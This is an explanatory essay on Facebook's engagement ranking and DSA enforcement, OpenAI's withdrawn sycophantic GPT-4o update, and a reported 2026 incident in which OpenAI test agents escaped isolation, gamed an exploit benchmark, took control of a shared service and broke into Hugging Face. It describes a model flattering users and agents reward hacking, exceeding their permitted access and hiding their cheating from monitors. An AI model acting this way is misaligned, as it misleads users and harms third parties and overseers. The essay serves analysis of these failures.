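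In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting *deep reshares*, posts reshared to people who neither know nor follow the original author. Early tests then showed that weakening downstream MSI for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed extending it to other subjects, Zuckerberg was open to a test, but she told colleagues, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

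By then Zuckerberg, who had the most authority, had both the finding and a tested remedy, so a lack of information does not explain the decision. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, gave a better defence when he said that people will find ways to exploit any ranking rule. A feed with fewer comments might also have been worse for some users. However, Facebook had introduced MSI as a measure of what was good for users, and its own research had cast doubt on that. Zuckerberg was judging the remedy by the metric it was supposed to correct. In August 2021, well over a year later, Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

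### Experiments on the feed

None of this shows that the formula changed anyone's political opinions. Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, told the Wall Street Journal that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. The largest experiments on the question took place around the November 2020 US election, when Meta let outside academics design studies with its researchers. The academics had the final say over the papers, while Meta's staff handled the raw data.

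In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues showed some consenting users the newest posts first, instead of the usual ranking, for three months. The study covered 23,391 people on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram, which Meta also owns. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook they saw about half as much uncivil content, but over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes, knowledge and hostility to the other party did not change detectably.

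A companion study by the same group tested something closer to the 2018 change by removing all reshares from some users' feeds. Among roughly 23,000 people, those without reshares saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about current events. The researchers again found no significant effect on polarisation. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut what 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no change in any of eight measures of attitudes.

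These large, careful experiments are evidence against the idea that changing a person's feed for a few months will change their politics. But they have the same weakness as the company's own tests. Each changed the feeds of a small fraction of users while everyone else, including every politician and publisher, kept posting for the ordinary ranking. They therefore could not show what would happen if parties no longer had a reason to make 80 per cent of their posts negative.

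Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) raised a different problem, which is that Meta had introduced 63 emergency measures around the election to limit misinformation and inflammatory content. They estimated that views of untrustworthy news fell by about a quarter. The comparison group in the chronological study therefore had a ranked feed with less untrustworthy news than usual for part of the study, so the criticism applies most to the finding about untrustworthy sources. Michael Wagner, a political communication scholar appointed as the project's independent observer, judged the research sound but called the arrangement "independence by permission", because Meta decided what the academics could examine.

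Later researchers avoided that dependence by studying X, formerly Twitter, without the company's help. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared what the platform's ranking showed 806 users with what a chronological feed would have shown them. Of the political posts the ranking chose, 62 per cent expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent of those in the chronological feed, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose. In a study of 1,256 users during the 2024 presidential campaign, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension and a language model to move hostile partisan posts up or down the feed. After ten days, users' warmth towards the opposing party had shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale, which the researchers compared to about three years of ordinary change in the United States. Nobody knows how long the effect would last.

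*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) may help explain why the Meta studies found so little. In 2023 the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Those who moved from a chronological to a ranked feed became more conservative on several current issues, but moving the other way had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after the researchers switched it off. The people in Meta's experiments had mostly used a ranked feed for years, so removing it for three months could not show what effect it had already had. However, X in 2023 was a different platform with a different owner, and the study found no significant change in hostility between the parties.

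### Where the data went

Ranking posts and selecting advertisements both depend on data about users, and Facebook had lost track of much of it. In a 2021 memo about new privacy laws, which Vice published the following year, privacy engineers in Facebook's advertising division compared users' data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake and asked how anyone could get it back into the bottle. They wrote that they did not have "an adequate level of control and explainability" over how the company's systems use data. Facebook therefore could not confidently promise that it would not use particular data for a particular purpose.

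European law requires such promises. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company may use personal data only for purposes compatible with the one it collected them for, a rule known as *purpose limitation*. Facebook had already broken with that principle by using phone numbers for advertising when users had given them to secure their accounts. A spokesperson told Vice that the memo left out Facebook's extensive controls and did not show that the company was breaking the law. Company representatives accepted, though, that Facebook did not have technical control over every piece of data.

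The same weakness emerged publicly in a lawsuit. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had bought data on 87 million Facebook users from an academic whose app only about 300,000 people had downloaded. In November 2019, users who had sued Facebook over this and similar sharing asked for everything it held on them. On 9 March 2022 Daniel Garrie, an expert whom the court had appointed to settle disputes over such requests, asked two senior engineers what some 55 internal systems contained. In testimony that The Intercept (2022) reported, Eugene Zarashaw, an engineering director, replied that he did not think any one person could answer. He said that engineers rarely drew diagrams of where data flowed, and that the code was often its own design document.

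Meta answered that nobody should be surprised if one engineer did not know where all user data was. That is fair, since nobody at Walmart could have named the farms that grew its mangoes from memory either. Zarashaw himself said that a significant team effort might produce an answer. The amount of effort is what matters, and the court's records give some idea of it.

In October 2021 Facebook argued that its data warehouse, Hive, had 12 million tables and no index by user, which made a search for one person's data nearly impossible. In December it said that a full team of engineers would need more than a year to build the necessary tools. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Amended Order Regarding Production of Named Plaintiff Data* (2022) records that on 11 April 2022, a month after the hearing, Facebook submitted a list of 11,051 tables that a classification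 tool had marked as possibly containing user identification numbers. Garrie then ordered a search of 500 of these tables, with each side choosing half. The list made the search manageable by narrowing it to about one table in every 1,086, although a marked table might hold nothing about these users and an unmarked one might hold data about them without their identification numbers.

Facebook also had records it had not mentioned. In June 2022 an employee testified that the company had preserved 137 Hive tables for legal reasons, probably since 2018, and it later admitted that it kept them partly because they related to the people suing it. It also had a tool called Switchboard that compiled a user's data for the police. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Plaintiffs’ Motion for Sanctions* (2023), Judge Vince Chhabria found "a sustained,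 concerted, bad-faith effort" to obstruct the plaintiffs. He ordered Facebook and its law firm to pay $925,078.51. Meta settled the privacy claims for $725 million, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Hit With $1 Million Fine For Misconduct In Litigation*.

The memo is better evidence of real ignorance than the testimony. Facebook gained in court by appearing unable to search its records, but the engineers who wrote the memo were trying to persuade their own managers to spend money. It seems very likely that no complete map of the data existed. The company then used the lack of a map to avoid handing over records it could find. A former employee who read the memo for Vice said the cost of fixing the mess gave Facebook an excuse for keeping so much private data.

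The company could have begun the repair sooner. A 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission already required it to run a reasonable privacy programme, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had broken that agreement. Meta (2025) has since described how it traces data automatically. Over several years, engineers first listed millions of tables, programs and models, recorded their structure and labelled what they held. Software now analyses the code to identify possible data flows and samples live traffic to detect actual ones.

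Meta says it will not use the religion someone enters on Facebook Dating to personalise its other products. If the same word later appears in another table, Meta's data-tracing software records a match with high confidence. If a program has turned a list of two religions into the number 2, the software cannot match them and passes the case to a person. For an AI model, the software records which data went in, but this record does not show what the model learned from them. Meta first asked every team to report its own data flows, and progress was slow, much as it was when banks' trading desks had to replace their own systems. Meta then built the tracing into code that all the teams shared.

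All this is Meta's own account. In the conference talk *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones*, Marsala (2025), a Meta engineer, reviewed early versions of the controls, including approaches that did not work. Meta (2025) says it has been cataloguing data for ten years, a period that includes both the memo and the hearing. That claim is compatible with the memo and the hearing, because a catalogue can list every table without showing how data moves between them.

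### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) legally requires large platforms to study what their systems do. Its strictest rules cover services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess their *systemic risks* every year and before introducing a feature likely to have a critical impact. Such risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health, children and fundamental rights. The services must consider their recommender systems in the assessment, take reasonable and effective measures against the risks, and pay an independent auditor to check their compliance. They must also give approved researchers access to data. Under these rules, Facebook would probably have had to assess the 2018 ranking change before launching it.

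The European Commission enforces these rules and can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Meta's revenue in 2025 was over $200 billion, according to the Associated Press' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, so its maximum fine would be more than $12 billion.

By early December 2026 the Commission had fined only two companies, according to Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users*. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 over transparency, and Temu, a Chinese online marketplace, €200 million in May 2026 for a poor risk assessment. Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site, according to The Brussels Times' *EU fines Temu €200m as mystery tests reveal unsafe baby toys*. An independent organisation bought goods from Temu for the Commission, and a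 very high percentage of the phone chargers it selected failed basic safety tests. In October the Commission accepted Temu's plan to assess its own platform properly, including whether its recommendations spread illegal goods.

Temu objected that the decision concerned its first assessment, from 2024, and did not reflect its current systems (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Tests Limits of Platform 'Risk Assessments' with €200 Million Temu Fine*). The Commission took almost 19 months from opening the case to imposing the fine, and a platform can change its ranking many times in that period.

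The European Commission has issued a series of preliminary findings against Meta, all of which Meta may contest before any fine. In October 2025 the Commission found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. TikTok replied that the Digital Services Act's demands conflict with European privacy law, according to The Independent's *EU accuses Meta and TikTok of breaching transparency rules*. In April 2026 the Commission found that Meta had not properly assessed the risk of children under 13 using its services. In July, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) covered infinite scrolling and highly personalised recommendations.

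In response to one part of the October case, Meta has promised to let users report illegal content in two clicks, down from between 11 and 20, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. The Commission accepted the promise on 30 November 2026 and gave Meta four months to carry it out.

Three days later the Commission issued preliminary findings on scam advertisements, which show that listing a risk in an assessment may do little to reduce it. Meta had listed scam advertising in each of its first four yearly assessments, and the risk had stayed largely the same, according to Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026). The Commission said Meta had not looked closely enough at common scam methods, such as AI-generated videos of celebrities praising an investment. Meta rejected the findings and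 said it had removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92 per cent of them before anyone complained. Those figures do not show how many it missed.

Meta also earns money from the advertisements it misses. Reuters reported in 2025 that internal documents attributed about 10 per cent of the company's 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, to advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too broad but gave no other figure, according to The Insider, a Russian news site. If the true figure were even a quarter of the estimate, the company would have a strong reason to prefer a vague assessment of this risk.

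### Who defines the risks

Critics of the DSA object that the platform still decides how to describe its own risks, chooses the evidence, judges how serious each risk is and proposes the remedy. Civil society groups that examined the first published assessments complained that platforms had written mostly about users' harmful posts and too little about the design of their own feeds. The auditor starts work after the platform has defined the problem, and the platform chooses and pays the auditor, as bond issuers pay rating agencies.

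The Commission seems to take this objection seriously, since several of its cases concern the quality of the assessment itself. However, it needs independent evidence to challenge an assessment. It could buy chargers on Temu and test them, but it cannot test a personalised feed in the same way, because every user's feed is different and the most important comparison is with a feed that nobody received. Access to data would help outside researchers make such comparisons, so a platform's delay in granting it matters a great deal. Browser extensions like the one Piccardi and colleagues used are a partial substitute, though they cannot follow a whole network of users or show how authors respond.

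The best evidence about the 2018 formula came from leaked memos by Facebook staff. The DSA requires platforms to keep the documents behind each risk assessment for at least three years and give them to the Commission on request, which could make leaks less necessary. It may also make managers wary of commissioning research that regulators and courts could later use against them. TechCentral.ie reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay nearly $16.7 billion to settle claims by most US states that it had designed addictive features and concealed internal research on their harms. A settlement that large could lead a company to study its products more honestly, or to study them less. Fines for weak risk assessments raise the cost of cutting research, but only if the Commission can tell that the research is missing.

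## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Facebook's engineers could look up the rule that ranked a post, because they had chosen how many points a comment or a like was worth. The developer of a language model has no such rule to consult, because the model's behaviour comes from training rather than from rules that someone wrote.

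### How developers tune a model

A language model contains billions of numbers, called *weights*, that determine how it continues a text. It first learns to predict the next words in a large collection of text, and its developer then tunes it for conversation. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this tuning. OpenAI first trains the model on ideal answers written by people or by other models. It then scores the model's answers to prompts using several *reward signals*, and software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

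The training signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. Engineers decide how much each signal counts, but they do not specify the resulting behaviour. Each adjustment slightly changes a huge number of weights, none of which is labelled with what it does. The model is an opaque component because an engineer can inspect every weight and still not know why it praised a bad idea.

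The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. OpenAI tests many such changes separately before combining them, and each of these had looked beneficial on its own. The company's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

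### How a modest weight reverses the result

Suppose a user asks whether to put their savings into a bad business idea. The main reward signal gives a candid answer 0.80 and a flattering one 0.70, while the signal for user approval gives them 0.50 and 0.90. If approval has a weight of w, the total score is

score = (1 − w) × main signal + w × approval

The candid answer scores higher than the flattering one as long as w, the weight on approval, is below 20 per cent. At 25 per cent, the candid answer scores 0.725 and the flattering one 0.750, although the main signal still counts three times as much as approval.

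A lead of 0.025 looks too small to matter, but tuning can magnify it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse a standard form of tuning that raises scores while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. In the ideal case, the chance of each answer is multiplied by e^(β × score) and then rescaled so that the chances add up to one. The number β measures how hard the training pushes. With only two possible answers,

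new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(β × flattery's lead in score)

The table assumes that the model initially flatters this user 20 per cent of the time and that β is 100. All the figures are invented because OpenAI has not published its own.

| Weight on approval | Candid answer's score | Flattering answer's score | Chance of flattery after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.800 | 0.700 | 0.001% |
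| 10% | 0.770 | 0.720 | 0.2% |
| 20% | 0.740 | 0.740 | 20% |
| 25% | 0.725 | 0.750 | 75% |
| 30% | 0.710 | 0.760 | 97% |

The same arithmetic shows how separate tests can miss a combined effect. Two changes might each raise the effective weight on approval from 10 to 16 per cent. Either one alone would leave the chance of flattery at about 3 per cent, so each would pass its own test. Together they would raise the weight to 22 per cent and the chance of flattery to about 40 per cent.

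Shapira and colleagues show that the effect of tuning is small when the original model strongly favours one kind of answer. If the model in the example had flattered only 0.1 per cent of the time, a 25 per cent weight on approval would have raised that to about 1.2 per cent. They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops flattery from increasing, which is 0.025 points in the example. To apply it, a developer must already have recognised flattery as a problem and be able to tell when the model is agreeing with something false.

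### The launch and the withdrawal

OpenAI narrowed many versions of the update to a handful that did well on tests of intelligence and safety, then tried them on a small number of users. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Four said users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. Results from offline tests, which use prepared sets of questions, also generally looked good. None of the tests required for a launch measured flattery, although OpenAI's rules for its models discouraged it.

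The user trial was a poor substitute for such a test. It measured whether people liked the answers, and the new reward signal had trained the model to produce answers that people liked. If users reward flattery, a flattering model will tend to do well in that kind of trial. Facebook made a similar mistake when it judged a fix for its ranking formula by the metric the formula maximised.

Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that none of them explicitly reported flattery during this hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's sources remember a clearer warning. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had found HH off, and three employees said the team had created a channel on Slack, the company's messaging service, to discuss the flattery. Both accounts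 could be true if that discussion never reached the formal test results. Either way, OpenAI knew that its specialists had doubts and launched the update because users had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT's praise was absurd. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. More seriously, the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI. Late on Sunday the company tried to reduce the flattery by changing the *system prompt*, the standing instructions given to the model with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

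In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. It did not say in either of its posts how many used the withdrawn version. That version was the default model for several days, so the number was probably in the hundreds of millions, though many of them may have made only routine requests, such as asking for a recipe, and noticed nothing.

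OpenAI then changed how it approves a release. It promised to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the user trials looked good. It also said it would add tests for flattery, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates. The promise to block launches is probably the most important change. OpenAI could already have held HH back, but in Ashby's terms that power added little variety if managers would not use it when the numbers were good.

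### How much models flatter, and what it does to people

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon tested whether 11 AI models approve of people's conduct more readily than other people do. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that each of these posters had behaved badly, but the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time on average. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of actions in a separate set that included deception and other harmful behaviour.

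The headline finding that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026 was that models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. That figure appears to be a gap in percentage points rather than a relative increase. For ordinary requests for advice, the preprint gives a human rate of 39 per cent and shows how far each model differs from it, with an average difference of 47 points. The models' average rate would therefore be about 86 per cent, more than twice the human rate. These rates exclude answers that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the user's actions, so only 885 of a typical model's 3,027 answers to these requests counted.

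The researchers then tested how flattery affects people. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds. Some talked to a model set up to flatter about as often as commercial ones do, and the others to a model that did not. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The study measured people's intentions just after the conversation, not whether they later apologised. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, neither a neutral tone nor telling people that the answer came from an AI reduced the effect.

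These results suggest that a thumbs-up is a misleading measure of good advice. But how much people prefer agreement varies a good deal with the setting. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, examined three public datasets of human choices between AI answers. It calculated how often the preferred answer agreed more with the user than the rejected one did, minus how often it agreed less. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. In all three, the most common result was a tie, and much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right.

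Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human feedback does not simply teach models to flatter, but their evidence is less reassuring about feedback like OpenAI's. Of the collections they studied, Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, most resembles ratings from ChatGPT users. When its users made moral or personal claims that the study classed as invalid, the gap in favour of agreement rose to 23.4 points. The gap was −2.3 points in the third collection, whose raters came from five countries and took part in a study of diverse values. A developer can therefore reduce the bias by changing whom it asks and how. However, even a weak preference can have a large effect after tuning, as the worked example shows.

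The same researchers gave 14 models a profile of the user just before the question. This raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points, which fits OpenAI's observation that memory sometimes made flattery worse. A model could therefore pass a test with an empty memory and then flatter a regular user more than it did in the test.

Newer models seem less prone to the most dangerous forms of agreement. OpenAI claims that GPT-5, released in August 2025, reduced flattery by more than two-thirds, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. Independent researchers found that GPT-5.2 was considerably safer than GPT-4o, and that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce delusions or unhealthy dependence. Those studies provide less evidence about everyday flattery, such as telling someone they were right to leave their rubbish in a tree.

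### Looking inside the model

Researchers in *interpretability* try to work out what a model's numbers do. When a model processes text, it computes intermediate numbers called *activations*, and some traits correspond to recognisable patterns in them. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, identified millions of such patterns in one of their models. When they strengthened one associated with flattering praise, the model praised users extravagantly.

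In 2025 Anthropic researchers and outside colleagues developed a way to measure flattery in two small, publicly available models. They compared a model's average activations when it flattered with its average activations when it did not, and used the difference as a measure. Further training that made a model more flattering shifted its activations along this measure. The researchers could also use it to identify, before training, examples likely to make a model more flattering.

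A gauge like this might well have caught the April update, but its builders first had to decide to look for flattery, and OpenAI's release process did not include even an ordinary test for it. Such a test is much simpler, since a tester can ask the model for opinions on a hundred bad business plans and count how often it praises them. As with paracetamol, the tester can measure the effect without knowing the mechanism. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed an evaluation for flattery in 2022, so OpenAI did not need a scientific advance to see the problem.

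Interpretability would be more valuable if it could reveal changes that nobody had thought to test for, but that is much harder. When Anthropic researchers traced the internal steps behind individual answers in 2025, they reported that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Explaining one answer is a far smaller task than listing everything an update has changed. In October 2026 Bhattacharjee and colleagues were still looking for the sources of flattery in training data, scoring instructions and user profiles, which all lie outside the model's weights. OpenAI's teams had taken a similar approach in April 2025, when they reviewed what had gone into HH and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

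### Whether this was an ordinary mistake

Software companies often release a faulty update, hear complaints and restore the old version. In a blog post, the software developer Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's second explanation to a good report on a service outage. On this view, a missing test let a bad version through, and the company noticed within two days and then added the test, all without anyone needing to understand the model's weights.

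This is a fair description of the release of HH, but it is less convincing about flattery in ChatGPT generally, because the version that OpenAI restored also had the problem. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, which included the March version that the company had just restored. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Users mocked HH's crude flattery within hours, while the March version, whose flattery was presumably less obvious, remained the default.

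Some warnings also came before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. The Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases do not prove that the chatbot caused the crises, and they are not specific to the few days when HH was in use. But they show why counting complaints was a poor safeguard, since people are unlikely to report a model for encouraging their delusions.

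OpenAI's commercial incentives also remained after the rollback. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure of success. In October, after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI says it wants people to return because the product is useful, but the return rate does not show whether they return for that reason or because the model flatters them. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study also wanted to return to the model that flattered them.

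GPT-4o became harder to withdraw as people grew attached to it. OpenAI tried to retire the model in August 2025 but restored it for paying customers after an outcry. One man said it had talked him out of suicide. The company withdrew it on 13 February 2026, saying that few people still used it. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, officials had said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. By then a California judge had decided to combine 13 lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users. In June, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026), 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on subjects including flattery and user retention.

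## OpenAI's agents in 2026 and the search for what they had done

Users noticed ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 within hours because they were talking to the model. In July 2026, OpenAI's research systems were running tens of thousands of AI agents that had no contact with customers. About 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. It then began searching its records for other things its agents had done, and by autumn it was warning organisations about events that had happened months earlier.

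### A test that some agents could not pass

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack faulty software. Each of its 898 tasks specifies a flaw, and an agent passes if it uses that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Scoring is automated. OpenAI runs the test without many of the safeguards in its products to find out the most a model could do.

According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident, 198 of the tasks have never been solved by any model. The people who built the test included impossible tasks unintentionally, because it is hard to tell in advance whether anyone can exploit a given flaw. They estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be attacked in the intended way, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by outside researchers whom OpenAI let in after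 the incident.

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that customers also use. Persistence helps an agent finish long tasks, since most go wrong at some point, but a persistent agent will also keep looking for something to try when the task has no solution.

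Suppose a pass earns one point and anything else earns nothing. If honest work succeeds 40 per cent of the time and cheating 2 per cent, honest work earns an average of 0.40 points and cheating 0.02. On an impossible task, honest work earns nothing, so cheating scores better however unlikely it is to succeed. A credit of 0.05 points for correctly reporting that a task is impossible would make honesty score better, but the scorer would have to know which tasks are impossible. If it gave the credit for every such report, agents would also give up on tasks they had a 3 or 4 per cent chance of solving honestly.

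The agents brought to the test habits they had learned from rewards during training. When OpenAI reviewed the training runs, it found that some tasks had accidentally been made unsolvable, or solvable only by going outside their bounds, and that agents had earned full reward for going outside them. In one of the runs that produced the research model, agents did this more often as training went on.

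The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join these discussions when it let them reason for longer.

### The warnings before the intrusion

Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate used weaknesses in shared software to contact one another, reach the internet and enter other organisations' systems. OpenAI's staff saw parts of this several times before the intrusion. The dates below come from the company's report.

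| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff saw and did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving one another notes during training | No sign that anyone noticed |
| About 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw an agent using the notes, and saw forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Probed the research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders let the test continue |
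| 4–5 July | Overloaded a shared service until it failed | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it |
| 7–8 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | Staff had repaired the service and restarted the tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No sign that anyone noticed |
| 19 July | Entered more of OpenAI's own systems | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders began stopping the test |
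| 20 July | | Responders connected the agents to Hugging Face |

The first note came from an agent that needed a file for its training task and could not get it. It asked any other agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own requests. A single request for a file is harmless, but these notes were evidence that runs were not separate, as OpenAI had assumed when it designed its research systems. The team that saw the notes in late May had this evidence 46 days before the intrusion. OpenAI does not say in its report whom the team told.

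There is a case for the decision of 27 June. ExploitGym tells agents to attack software, so a monitor that looks for attacks will also flag runs that are going as planned. If a monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of 30,000 agents and correctly flags ten that have escaped, only one alert in 31 is real. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the company took the activity for part of the test, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). However, the responders had looked beyond the alert and discovered that agents were using a shared service as a message board, which was not part of the test. The on-call staff still advised that nobody needed to stop it.

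By 5 July the responders knew that agents had taken control of the service. They shut it down, cancelled the agents' access, closed the weaknesses they had found and told the software's maker. OpenAI restarted the tests two days later. It admits in its report that the message board and its significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at that time. The responders to the June alert had identified the board nine days before the repairs were finished.

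Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had been in its systems. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the break-in. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July.

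By then the agents had downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code collections and obtained login details for many of its systems. According to California's account in Infobae, the company's security team spent two weeks on the repairs.

California's Attorney General and OpenAI give different accounts of how the company found out about the attack. According to the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In OpenAI's report, the company's own alert came first, and OpenAI then approached Hugging Face. In both accounts, OpenAI was unaware of the intrusion while it was happening.

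### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. Two people from METR and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no fee, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents. The scope excluded the notes in May, the agents' later entry into OpenAI's own systems and the company's handling of the incident. The investigators therefore learned a great deal about what the agents did but very little about what OpenAI's managers knew.

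OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published account, except for a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators state that, apart from cuts they mark in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They admit that some of their drafting and editing decisions were affected by the thought that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders. The arrangement resembles Meta's election studies, which their independent observer called "independence by permission". In OpenAI's favour, it invited the team back twice to fill gaps in the data and handed over more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions.

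METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly took part. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they were generally inclined to help the other agents and expected the attack to do so.

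METR's investigators concluded that most agents wanted information about the scorer more than they wanted answers. OpenAI's report instead describes agents looking for solutions online. METR's account is more convincing, because many agents were already sure that their tasks were impossible and had worked out what the hidden data must be. They thought they could not use it, because OpenAI had warned in its instructions that an agent would fail if it got the data in any way but the intended one, and they expected the scorer to check. Hundreds of agents attacked another company to learn how to get past this check, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built it into its version of the test.

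The warning influenced the agents, but many responded by trying to hide their cheating. OpenAI had stated a rule in the instructions but rewarded something else in the score, as a delivery company might forbid speeding and pay a bonus for early arrival.

METR acknowledges several limits to this work. Its transcripts cover a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board, and agents also communicated in other places. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified small passages as experiments. The investigators found no large falsification but cannot rule one out. They could not question the research model, because OpenAI had withdrawn it. Many of the transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so AI models did most of the reading, and the investigators expect those models made errors that nobody caught.

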